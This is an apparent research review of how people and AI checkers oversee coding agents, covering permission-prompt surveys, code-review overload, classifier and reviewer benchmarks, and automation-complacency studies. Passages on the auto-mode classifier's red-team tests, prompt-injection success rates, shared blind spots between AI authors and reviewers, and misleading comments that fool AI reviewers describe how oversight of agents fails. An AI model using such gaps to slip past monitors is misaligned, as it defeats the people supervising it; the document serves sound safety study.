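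Approving a familiar, harmless command without a close look can be sensible, and the survey didn't ask how risky each command was. But developers who gave agents more autonomy didn't report more safeguards. Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines a change adds or removes, less often approved four types of action, including destructive commands, without a close look.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115 others. About 48% of those who answered the questions on permission requests said they read them carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, but 77% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. If people do concentrate on those requests, the very high approval rates in Claude Code's logs are less alarming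 than they look.

### How much autonomy developers accept

Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues (*You Shall Not Pass!*, 2026) asked 448 Microsoft developers to say in their own words where they did and didn't want AI in their work. Three language models sorted the 1,535 answers by the most autonomy the developer would allow the AI, and two researchers checked a sample. In 74% of answers, the developer wanted to approve the AI's work before it took effect, wanted only suggestions, or wanted no AI at all. Another 10% would let the AI go ahead unless someone vetoed it, and 16% would let it work with almost no human involvement. Developers accepted the least autonomy in design, planning, mentoring and communication.

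The researchers expected people to allow AI less autonomy on tasks they felt accountable for. Accountability didn't clearly predict the overall level of autonomy, but developers who felt more accountable were less likely to let AI produce the work rather than only advise. A developer with a 50% chance of allowing this would have about a 45% chance if she felt one standard deviation more accountable. One developer said of code review that "marking my approval puts my name on it". A developer who has to answer for the result may prefer to produce it herself because she then knows what is in it.

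In this survey, accountability made developers more reluctant to delegate work to AI, but had no clear effect on whether they let AI proceed without sign-off once they delegated it. This casts some doubt on the idea that making engineers responsible will keep them checking. Developers were more likely to keep sign-off for work they identified with, and more willing to give it up on demanding tasks. A one-standard-deviation increase in demand would raise a 50% chance of giving up sign-off to about 55%. This effect is small but unfortunate, because faults are probably hardest to spot in demanding work.

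These are preferences for the next one to three years, and practice may differ. When Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy developers actually gave their agents, differences between people accounted for 28% of the variation and differences between activities for only 2%. Choudhuri and colleagues stress the kind of task, but in their model everything they measured, including the task, explains only 7% of the variation, while unexplained differences between developers account for another 42%. A company that leaves permissions to its engineers will therefore get very uneven oversight, even on similar work.

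Wu and colleagues also asked what would make developers grant more autonomy. Of 175 usable answers, 66% asked for more reliable work, and 59% asked for at least one of three other things:

- 35% wanted agents to be observable, showing what they do and why.
- 34% wanted them bounded by permissions, approval points and limits on sensitive data.
- 19% wanted mistakes to be reversible, through checkpoints, rollback or a sandbox, an isolated environment where an agent can do little damage.

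*To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) found similar wishes among 860 Microsoft developers. They wanted an agent to have explicit limits on its authority and no more access than a task needs. They also wanted records of where its output came from and signals of when it was uncertain.

These requests fit the shift toward limits that Narayanan and Kapoor predict. Limits and rollback can reduce the harm from a fault nobody notices, though rollback can't undo the leak of a password. Observability helps only if someone checks what the agents did, and just 20% of Wu and colleagues' respondents said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

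### Overloaded reviewers and authors who don't check

The studies described so far mostly concern people supervising their own agents. In *When Agentic Coding Breaks Code Review*, Greiler (2026), who has advised companies on code review for over a decade, distinguishes two ways that review by a colleague can fail. In what she calls surrender, reviewers still value review but can't keep up, so they approve changes after a superficial look, leave them waiting or let them through unread. In exploitation, the author hasn't properly checked the change, or gives no sign of having done so, and the reviewer feels like the first person to seriously try to understand it.

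Suppose two reviewers each receive ten agent-written changes a day. The first has time for only six, although the engineers who submitted the changes have read, tested and explained them all. Smaller changes or more reviewers would help her. The second has time for all ten, but finds that several don't solve the intended problem, which the engineers who submitted them would have noticed had they tried them. This reviewer needs those engineers to read, test and explain their changes, and to show what they checked. Greiler adds that a tidy summary written by the agent wouldn't count as evidence that they had done so.

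Reviewers who feel exploited may put less effort into reviewing. That leaves more work for their colleagues, who can then fall behind. An author who isn't lazy can also cause this problem if agents produce changes faster than she can follow.

Wu and colleagues' survey contains signs of problems with both capacity and responsibility. In it, 69% of respondents agreed that line-by-line review couldn't keep up with agent-written code, and half said they sometimes approved agent code they didn't fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. Review by a colleague matters more if developers pass on code they only partly understand, but only 21% said they relied on another developer to review agent code.

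Greiler's account comes from her consulting, correspondence and public discussions, so it can't show how common either failure is. She also cites figures from companies that sell engineering tools, such as a 31% rise in changes merged without review, but warns that those companies have commercial incentives. The doubling of approvals without comment at He and colleagues' firm looks more like surrender, but the record doesn't show how well authors had checked their changes first.

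### Why engineers distrust AI code and approve it anyway

Sonar, a company that sells code-checking tools, surveyed 1,149 developers in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). It reports that 96% don't fully trust AI-generated code to be functionally correct, but only 48% always check it before committing it.

Sonar counted only people who "completely agreed" as trusting the code or always checking it. The 96% therefore includes people who somewhat agreed that they trusted the code, and the 48% leaves out a further 27% who somewhat agreed that they always check. Counting both groups, about three-quarters claim to check at least most of the time. Sonar's cutoff widens the apparent gap between distrust and checking, which its products are meant to fill. Sonar also advertises that users of its product are 44% less likely to have outages caused by AI code, but teams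 that buy checking tools may have been more careful to begin with.

Even so, the gap is probably real, since the two academic surveys also found people approving things they had reason to question. Its size is uncertain because people don't describe their own checking very accurately. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Twenty said they had judged labelled and unlabelled code by the same criteria. As a group, though, participants spent longer looking at labelled code, up to 60% longer for the more complex pieces. The researchers had planted faults in the code but didn't score who found them, so it's unclear whether the extra time helped.

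Engineers can distrust AI code in general and still approve individual changes without checking them. An engineer who believes that one change in twenty is faulty has good reason not to trust the agent fully. But she also expects 19 of every 20 checks to find nothing, so she may check less than her firm would like, as the economic models predict.

Permission prompts make checking even less rewarding. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the point of working faster. The prompts can also be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports of agents damaging files and found that failures of user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt didn't show what the command would do. For example, a request to run a setup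 script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever the script contains, so even a distrustful user learns almost nothing from reading the prompt carefully.

Some people approve quickly because they rely on other safeguards. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 82% were more willing to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. An engineer working in a sandbox with good backups can distrust her agent and still do little harm by approving everything. If she approves everything on a live customer database, a single approval could do lasting damage. The 61% in Wu and colleagues' survey may include people in both situations, because the researchers didn't ask where the approved commands ran.

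## Experiments on people and AI systems checking AI-written software

Experimenters measure the detection rate, which logs and surveys can't provide, by planting faults or going back to faults that came to light later, and counting how many a checker catches. In recent experiments, people added almost nothing to an AI checker's detection rate when reviewing agents' commands, but a good deal when reviewing pull requests.

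### One dangerous command in a session

Before making auto mode the default in Claude Code, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers answered an agent's permission prompts in a purpose-built environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because only the text was different. Anthropic also ran its auto-mode classifier on the same commands.

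| | Person refused | Person approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the commands, and the classifier caught 89.0%. If either could block a command, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%. A person approving every action would therefore have added about half a percentage point to the classifier's detection rate.

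That contribution is small partly because people and the classifier tended to miss the same commands. The testers refused 15% of the commands the classifier blocked, but only 5% (six of 116) of those it allowed. If their misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of those 116.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Older vigilance experiments found similar declines. But the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been those who clicked fastest from the start, so the drop could partly reflect differences between testers.

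### Would engineers do better on their own systems?

Anthropic sells the product that did better in this comparison, so an independent replication would be useful. Still, chance could shift the human figure by only about two percentage points either way, and a different choice of commands would close the gap only if it changed the result enormously.

The setting probably made the testers less likely to refuse dangerous commands in some ways and more likely in others. They had no database to lose and no colleagues to answer to, so many of them might have refused the same command on a live system. But they knew someone was evaluating them, and the commands were clearly dangerous, unlike a harmful command hidden in a script.

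The detection rates are also hard to interpret without false-alarm rates, since a tester who refused every prompt would have scored 100%. Anthropic doesn't report false-alarm rates for the testers or the classifier in this experiment, though the classifier's 0.4% false-alarm rate in earlier tests suggests that it doesn't reach 89% detection by blocking everything.

The experiment's main limit is that each test concerned a single command. A checker can often recognise a destructive command from its text, but can't tell from the text of a database design that it will fail under next year's traffic. The experiment is therefore good evidence for replacing routine permission prompts but weak evidence about people who judge plans or designs. It also didn't test people under auto mode, where they see only the few actions that the agent can't get past the classifier. They may pay more attention to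 a rare prompt than to the fiftieth in a row.

Two outside organisations tested the classifier against deliberate attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, and it also improved on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. Trajectory Labs tried 72 prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a web page or file to hijack an agent, ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But attacks on Anthropic's latest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time with the checks turned off, so nearly all the resistance came from the models rather than the checks. The benefit of a checker is clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, where attacks succeeded 19% of the time with full access and 6% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer on.

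### The comparison of real sessions

The lower rate of serious harm in flagged auto-mode sessions (2.4%, against 6.3% with manual approval) supports the same conclusion, but it is much weaker evidence. The gap held at every level of severity, so it doesn't depend on the threshold Anthropic chose for "serious".

Even if users had not chosen their own mode, the way the safety systems flag sessions could create a gap between the modes. Suppose each mode had 10,000 sessions, ten of them seriously harmful, and the safety systems flagged all ten. If they flagged 160 sessions in total in manual mode and 420 in auto mode, the harmful shares of flagged sessions would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe.

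The figures could equally be biased against auto mode. Auto mode lets an agent work for longer without interruption, so each session may contain more actions that could go wrong. Its advantage in harm per action would then be larger than these figures suggest. Anthropic could settle the question by randomly assigning modes to users who agree to it and counting harm across all their sessions.

### Reading code with an AI label

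People seem less careless when they read code. In the eye-tracking study by Khojah and colleagues, practitioners spent longer on code falsely labeled as AI-generated. Each participant reviewed four short Python files. Some passages were labeled as the work of a fictional tool, CodeForgeAI, and shown with the prompt that had supposedly produced them. The researchers rotated the labels so that some participants saw a passage with a label and others saw the same passage without one.

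The label added about five seconds to a six-line passage that normally took about 15 seconds, and about 15 seconds to a more complex 25-line passage. But the length of participants' eye movements between fixations didn't change. Short movements suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so people spent more time on labelled code without reading it in finer detail.

The prompt may account for some of the extra time. Fourteen of the 32 participants used it in their review, and several repeatedly compared it with the code to see whether they matched. They might have done the same with a written request to a human colleague.

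This result counts against the idea that people automatically approve AI code, although the study didn't measure detection. It is compatible with the testers' poor performance, because Khojah and colleagues' participants reviewed only four files, in an hour-long session with an eye tracker on the screen, and hadn't first seen a long run of faultless AI work that could make them less careful.

### Monperrus's case against human code review

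Monperrus argues that companies would do better without human reviewers for most code. He claims that agents can serve every goal of code review at lower cost than people, and that human review of AI code gives no real assurance and can't keep up with the volume. In his view, mandatory human review now costs more than it is worth. He would keep human approval for high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code for which a named person must answer.

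Monperrus lists four goals of code review: finding defects, enforcing standards, passing on knowledge and keeping the team aware of how the code is changing. Enforcing standards is the easiest to automate, and simple programs have checked formatting for decades, but finding defects is harder. Monperrus points out that agents resolve over 80% of the tasks in SWE-bench, a collection of real faults from public Python projects. He adds that AI reviewers write comments roughly as good as those of trained people, but neither result measures how many defects an agent finds.

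SWE-bench gives the agent a description of a fault and asks for a repair, whereas a reviewer has to notice the fault without being told about it. In *CR-Bench-v2*, Pereira, Sinha and colleagues (2026) traced 174 SWE-bench faults back to the pull requests that introduced them and asked AI reviewers to examine those pull requests. The best systems found about a third of the faults. Google's Gemini Code Assist found 8%, even though AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful. A company that judged the tool by how useful its comments seemed would have badly overestimated its detection rate.

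Newer agents do far better. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) introduces CRBugBench, a benchmark built from 1,000 bugs in 98 public projects. Human reviewers had caught half of the bugs before the merge and missed the other half, which were reported later. The agents reviewed the original changes without being told that they contained bugs, and a bug counted as found if one of an agent's top five comments identified it. The best agent, which used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, found 71.9% of the bugs, compared with 47.7% for Opus 4.6, the model from five months earlier.

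The benchmarks' results seem to differ mainly because of the models tested. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, was tested on both and found about a third of the bugs in Pereira and colleagues' test and about a third of the late-discovered bugs in CRBugBench. Agents released since July may do better than 71.9%.

### Where AI reviewers fail

Tests on public projects probably overstate how well the agents perform. When Yang and colleagues repeated the test on 800 bugs from two large private codebases, performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Reviewers could see the bug in the changed lines in 23% of the private cases, compared with 46% of the public ones, but this difference explained only a fifth of the gap. Memorization may explain some of the rest, because a model's training data could have included later bug fixes from the public projects.

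The agents opened the file containing the bug in 96% of runs but correctly identified the bug in only 56%. They mostly read and searched, and ran code in just 8% of their steps. They did worse on large changes and on changes that mixed several kinds of file.

Some failures occurred because the models relied on the author's explanation of the code. In one case, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, yet every model endorsed it. When an agent writes a change, it usually writes the comments and description too, so a confidently stated mistake in them could mislead an AI reviewer in the same way.

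CRBugBench doesn't measure false alarms, which matter if an AI reviewer can block a merge. Suppose 50 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and the reviewer catches 72% of those but also flags 10% of the good ones. It raises 36 real alarms and 95 false ones, and someone has to tell them apart. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) warns that detailed prompts can make this worse by leading models to report errors in correct code. Projects adopted 16.6% of AI reviewers' code suggestions and 56.5% of human ones, according to *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026). Some of the suggestions they didn't adopt may have been right, but reading them still took time.

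### What a human reviewer adds

Yang and colleagues calculated how many bugs people and the best agent would catch between them. The table shows their result next to the one for dangerous commands.

| | Dangerous commands | Known bugs in pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 13.6% | 50% |
| AI alone | 89.0% | 71.9% |
| Both | 89.6% | 82.1% |
| Share of the AI's misses that the person caught | 5% | 36% |

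In code review, people caught over a third of the bugs the best agent missed. But Yang and colleagues chose the bugs so that people had caught 50% of them, and the figure therefore doesn't measure how well people review. If people had caught only a quarter of the known bugs, and the agent's detection rates for the bugs people caught and the bugs they missed had stayed the same, adding a person would have raised detection by about five percentage points instead of ten. The benchmark also can't include bugs that nobody found.

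The human reviewers' work dates from 2015 onwards, so much of it concerned code written by people, in amounts the reviewers could manage. Their reviews may be less valuable now that agents write the code and a reviewer has twice as much to read. Monperrus's claim that human review gives no genuine assurance is too strong in general, but it could be true of an overloaded team. His argument about volume is better supported, given what happened at the firm that doubled its output.

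People were better than agents at catching problems that make code hard to maintain, but worse at catching severe bugs and reliability problems. Using both is therefore useful, provided they review the code separately. Yang and colleagues cite an experiment in which expert developers received AI-written reviews. The developers found more of the minor issues but no more of the serious ones, and saved no time. The AI comments had drawn their attention elsewhere. A team that wants the full 82% may therefore need people to review the code before seeing the AI's comments.

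### Is the extra detection worth the cost?

Monperrus says that the cost of mandatory human review already exceeds its benefit for routine changes, but he offers no calculation. CRBugBench allows a rough one. Suppose 5% of changes contain a bug of the kind in the benchmark, and a human review takes half an hour. A person working alongside the best agent catches an extra 10.2 bugs in every 100. The number of reviews needed to catch one more bug is

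1 / (0.05 × 0.102) ≈ 196

which takes about 98 hours. Human review would then pay for itself only if the average escaped bug cost more than 98 hours of work. That seems unlikely for the colour of a button and quite possible for a payment system. If only 2.5% of changes were faulty, the threshold would double. The estimate supports Monperrus's division between routine and high-risk changes, and it depends on someone being able to tell them apart beforehand.

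It also considers only bugs, and Monperrus's own sources suggest that this leaves out a lot. He cites Microsoft research that found code review most valuable for passing on knowledge and keeping code maintainable, rather than for catching deep bugs. He uses this to show that people are poor at finding defects, but it also means that an agent could find defects better than people do and still not replace most of the value of review.

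Monperrus expects agents to pass on knowledge by writing explanations and summaries on request. He concedes that teams could lose the informal conversations in which people learn how a system works, and recommends pair programming and mentoring to compensate. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* found that over 95% of AI comments concerned defects or code improvements, while people also commented to build understanding and share knowledge. An agent could write such comments if asked, but it is unclear whether engineers would learn as much from them. Monperrus's claim about knowledge has less evidence behind it than his other claims.

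### Shared errors between author and reviewer

The detection rates above come mostly from bugs that people wrote, and an AI reviewer may do worse on code from a model that shares its blind spots. In the earlier example with 50 faulty changes, a machine checker that caught 50% instead of 80% would let 25 through, more than the 20 that got through when people reviewed the smaller volume.

Models often share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that both erred chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Choosing at random among the wrong options would have produced 33%. When both models erred, those from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. If that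 pattern continues, better models will be less useful as checks on one another than their individual scores suggest.

Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. Each grader overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked wrong answers correct when it had made the same mistake. Code review by a model would be similar, although picking an answer from a list is a much narrower task than writing a program.

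*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested review more directly, planting 150 errors in 30 AI-written items, which were a mix of code, tutorials and presentation scripts. Two reviews by the model that had written the material together found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of those reviews with one by GPT-5.4, a model from a different company, raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by GPT-5.4 did almost as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from its being a different model.

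The mixed pair still missed many of the same errors. The authoring model found 56 of the 150 and GPT-5.4 found 64. If their misses had been unrelated, the pair would have found

0.373 + 0.427 − (0.373 × 0.427) ≈ 64%

of the errors, not 56.7%. Part of the shortfall may simply be that some errors were hard for any reviewer to spot.

Song's experiment has serious weaknesses. Software matched comments to errors without a human check, and Song could not verify the records of the same-model reviews against the original output. The authoring model had also inserted the errors on purpose rather than overlooking them, so the experiment probably understates any shared blind spot. The same model found 56, 37 and 29 errors in three runs, which is hard to reconcile with Monperrus's description of agent review as "deterministic".

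Monperrus acknowledges the problem and suggests requiring several different models to all approve a change before it goes through. In a longer version of his paper, he lists shared failures between AI authors and reviewers as a question for future research and calls for experiments that vary both models. Such an experiment would need naturally occurring errors rather than planted ones. Until somebody runs it, a company can't assume that a reviewer's benchmark score applies to code from a related model.

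### Do models favour their own work?

A reviewer might also recognise a fault but be lenient towards work that resembles its own. In Hong's tests at Epoch AI, models preferred their own output to better human work. This is a concern for a company that uses one model as both author and judge, but the models may prefer a style rather than their own work. A strong model can also be right to prefer its own answer, and *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) criticises early research for failing to separate such cases from bias.

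*Style, Not Self* (2026) separated self-preference from differences in code quality for short programs by having a third model judge the same pairs of solutions. Claude Haiku chose its own solution over one by the Chinese model DeepSeek 75% of the time, but a neutral judge, Gemini, also chose Claude's 63% of the time. Much of the remaining gap came from a preference for documentation. When only one solution included a written description of the code, Claude picked that one 84% of the time. After the researchers removed such differences in style, Claude showed no statistically significant preference for its own code. DeepSeek, whose code is terse, usually preferred the other model's.

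Other tests also suggest that the bias is limited. *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision* (2026) examined whether four models resisted corrections to their own drafts when a program could verify that the corrections were right, and found little or no such bias. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026), three coding agents scored 117 AI-written research papers. The agents differed far more in strictness than in how they treated their own work.

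Shared ignorance therefore looks like a bigger danger than favouritism. A company can reduce favouritism by hiding the author and standardising the style, but neither step supplies knowledge that the reviewer lacks. The preference for documentation is a separate problem, because agents can document wrong code as neatly as correct code.

### What tests and proofs can settle

A check that doesn't rely on any model's judgment avoids both problems. A test runs the program on chosen inputs and compares the results with what they should be. It can be very reliable for those inputs, but covers no others. A machine-checked proof covers every input that the specification allows. Someone writes the specification in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker verifies each step of an argument that the code meets it. For a program f, the proof establishes that

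for every input x, if P(x) is true, then Q(x, f(x)) is true

P is the condition the program's input is assumed to meet, and Q is the condition its output must meet. It doesn't matter who wrote the code or the proof, because the checker rejects any invalid step. If the checker is sound and the formal description of the system is accurate, a shared blind spot can't cause a violation of Q to be missed.

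The difficulty is now in writing P and Q correctly. Suppose the online shop's specification says only that no order may lead to two charges. A program that never charges anyone satisfies it. The shop could instead require exactly one charge for each confirmed order. But if it defines an order by the customer and the amount, someone who deliberately buys two identical gift cards pays for only one. A proof checker would accept that program too, because it meets the specification.

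Zietsman (2026), in *The Specification as Quality Gate*, ran three small experiments on how well reviewers find bugs without a specification. Each used five short functions with one planted bug in each. Claude found all five textbook bugs every time. It did less well when the bug broke a professional rule that a reader couldn't infer from the code. In one function, the bug swapped the fuel reserves that aviation rules require for jet and piston aircraft. Claude missed it in all five attempts and declared the wrong values correct. OpenAI's Codex also missed it every time, while Gemini always caught it. All four reviewers in that experiment missed a bug that broke a medical coding rule in every run.

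Executable specifications, which state the required behaviour as tests, caught all the bugs in the three experiments. This was almost inevitable, because Zietsman wrote them to target known bugs. A mistake in the setup was more informative. In the first version of one experiment, comments in the code stated the professional rules, which gave Claude something to check the code against, so Zietsman had to remove them to test review without a specification. A company may therefore gain more by writing down its rules, especially internal rules that no model could have learned in training, than by adding another AI reviewer.

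An agent can also draft the specification, but if nobody reads it, the proof shows only that the code does what the agent decided it should do. If the specification is much shorter than the code, a reviewer who knows what the customer needs makes better use of her time by reading it than by reading all the code. She would have to check separately for problems the specification doesn't cover, such as code that is hard to maintain or an agent's query to the live customer database.

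Some of Khojah and colleagues' participants already worked this way, treating the prompt as the requirement and checking the code against it. When the code didn't match the prompt, one participant would ask the author, "did you actually intend to have this code". The mistake might be in the code or in the prompt.

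## Experiments on monitoring automation in aviation, medicine and security screening

Most experiments on people who check AI-written software last an hour or less, which is too short to show how attention changes over months of good results. Psychologists have studied the same problem for much longer in cockpits, control rooms and clinics. Much of this research went on to examine an argument that Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, made in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the parts of a job they can specify and leave people with the rest, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that people do this work badly.

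Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep watching a display where little happened for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because "people can write down numbers without noticing what they are". An engineer can likewise approve a pull request without noticing what it changes.

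Bainbridge also pointed out that a firm installs a computer because it decides better than the operator, then asks the operator to confirm that it is deciding well. The operator can't follow the computer's reasoning at full speed, so he can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She called this "an impossible task". That is too strong for some engineering work, because checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. A reviewer who could never have invented a fast sorting method can still test whether it sorts correctly. Her argument applies better to decisions that are hard to test in advance, such as a database design that will fail only under next year's traffic.

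### Missed faults in a simulated cockpit

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the first experimental evidence that complacency harms performance. They tested 40 people in two experiments with a simple flight simulation. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, describe in detail what appears to be the first of these experiments, which had 24 participants.

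Each participant did two jobs by hand, keeping a moving target centred with a joystick and pumping fuel between tanks to hold the levels steady. Software did a third job, monitoring four temperature and pressure gauges. Sixteen times in every ten minutes, a gauge drifted out of position. The software usually detected and corrected the drift. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to press a key. Participants knew that the software was imperfect and that they had to catch whatever it missed.

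Some participants used software that always caught 14 of every 16 faults, and others used software that always caught nine. For the rest, the software alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, the people with constant reliability caught only about a third of the faults the software missed, while those with varying reliability were soon catching over 80%. The researchers then switched the software off for the last 20 minutes. The constant-reliability group improved but never caught up with the other group.

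It made no significant difference whether the software with constant reliability missed two faults in each block or seven. Parasuraman and colleagues suggest that people who see unchanging automation judge it early and stop revising that judgment. If so, predictable reliability reduces attention more than infrequent misses do, at least within this range. But the subgroups were small, and even the better software failed far more often than a good coding agent is likely to. The researchers thought complacency might still limit performance with software that was 99% reliable.

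In the second experiment, participants only had to watch the gauges, and they caught failures very efficiently whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This result is central to the explanation in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review by Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey. They argue that complacency arises when other tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as novices, and simple practice doesn't remove it. They found that automation bias also affects experts and can occur in teams, and that training and instructions don't prevent it.

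On this account, an engineer who runs four agents while writing a design document is like the people flying by hand, while one who sits down to read a single pull request is closer to those who only had to watch the gauges. A firm might therefore gain more by giving reviewers uninterrupted time than by reminding them to be careful.

### More automation, worse failures

Automation can take over a little of a job or nearly all of it. Christopher Wickens, a psychologist who has worked on this question for NASA, uses the example of an aid that prevents collisions between aircraft. It can display all nearby traffic or only the most threatening aircraft, suggest that the pilot climb or turn left, or order a climb. Each step raises the degree of automation because it leaves the pilot less to work out.

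Onnasch and Wickens (2013), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined 18 studies that had varied the degree of automation. With more automation, people performed better while it worked and worse when it failed. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares this to felling a tree: "the higher the tree, the harder it falls". People also knew less about the state of the system when more was automated, though that effect was weak.

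In a University of Michigan experiment, people steered a simulated robotic arm past hazards by hand, with a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line for them. After participants had practiced for several hours and completed six trials without a system fault, the researchers disabled the hazard warning and gave the system wrong coordinates, which sent the line into a table. The autopilot had helped most during normal trials, but its users did worst on the faulty one. The guidance line helped less in normal trials but reduced performance little when it was wrong.

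Another experiment suggests that an additional display can help people handle an automated aid's errors. In it, 48 people with air-traffic-control experience used an aid that recommended how to separate aircraft on a collision course. After several blocks without an error, the aid recommended a manoeuvre that would have caused a conflict with another aircraft. Participants with only the usual map view handled this much worse than they had handled correct recommendations, but the drop was much smaller for those who also had a side view showing altitudes.

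Wickens calls this transparency, a term he uses both for explanations of what automation is doing and for displays of the data it uses. The side view displayed that data, so controllers could see the conflict for themselves without relying on the aid's explanation of its decision. The equivalent for a coding agent would be its test output and the commands it ran, rather than its summary of them.

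Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that results like these can predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones and behave in ways that nobody can deduce from laboratory data. This is a fair reason to question the size of the effect, because an engineering team has colleagues, tests and release stages that a student steering a robotic arm lacks. There is less reason to question the effect's direction, since someone who has done less of the work usually knows less about it.

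### Faults the aid misses and faults it introduces

Automation bias covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person overlooks a problem because the aid didn't flag it. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong instruction from the aid despite evidence against it. In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both with 80 students in another flight simulation. Half had an aid that announced events and recommended responses, and half had only their gauges and map. The researchers told the students with the aid that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right.

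The students each faced 100 events. The aid was correct for 88, silent for six and wrong for six.

| Average result | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events that the aid got right | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| Events overlooked, out of the six where the aid was silent | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of six | 3.9 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.7 | 83.7 |

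Students with the aid overlooked over ten times as many of the six unannounced events and followed about two-thirds of the wrong instructions. Yet they did better overall, because the aid was usually right. These figures allow a rough estimate of how often an aid can fail before people are better off without it. It gained the students about 0.13 correct responses for each event it got right, and cost them about 0.52 for each event it got wrong or missed. The break-even failure rate f satisfies

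0.13 × (1 − f) = 0.52 × f

which gives f ≈ 20%. The calculation assumes that all errors cost the same. If the events an aid misses are ten times as harmful as the others, the break-even rate is only about 2.4%.

The students who used the aid checked it too little even though they underrated it. They guessed on average that it announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so overconfidence in the aid doesn't explain their errors. In Lijo's model of review, someone who underrates an AI should check it too much. The students behaved more like the developers in Sonar's survey, who distrust AI code in general but don't always check it.

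Medical studies have found both kinds of error among professionals. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, describes an eye-tracking study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. Each interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. The median share of AI-missed cancers that readers detected fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors. But it compares the same readers on the same cases, so it isolates the effect of the missing prompt well.

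A better-known experiment by Dratsch and colleagues (2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each to a standard category of cancer risk. They believed a new AI product was suggesting the category, but the researchers had written the suggestions. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

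| Radiologists' experience | Correct with a correct suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists got more than half the cases wrong when the suggestion was wrong. The table probably overstates the harm because it compares reading with wrong advice to reading with correct advice, not to reading alone. Some of the drop in accuracy may therefore come from losing helpful advice rather than from being misled. Also, no patient's care depended on the answers.

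Trials with real patients are more encouraging. The Swedish MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported breast screening or to the standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and AI reduced their reading workload by 44%. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI (1.55 against 1.76 per 1,000), so missed cancers did not rise as detection increased. Randomised trials of colonoscopy also found that AI raised detection.

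These results are compatible with the eye-tracking study because, if the AI misses few cancers, readers can gain more on the cancers it flags than they lose on the ones it misses. For the same reason, Skitka's students did better with an aid that made them less vigilant. MASAI is the best evidence from any field that people can catch more while looking at less. But it tested one AI system in one national programme, on a task where a radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it.

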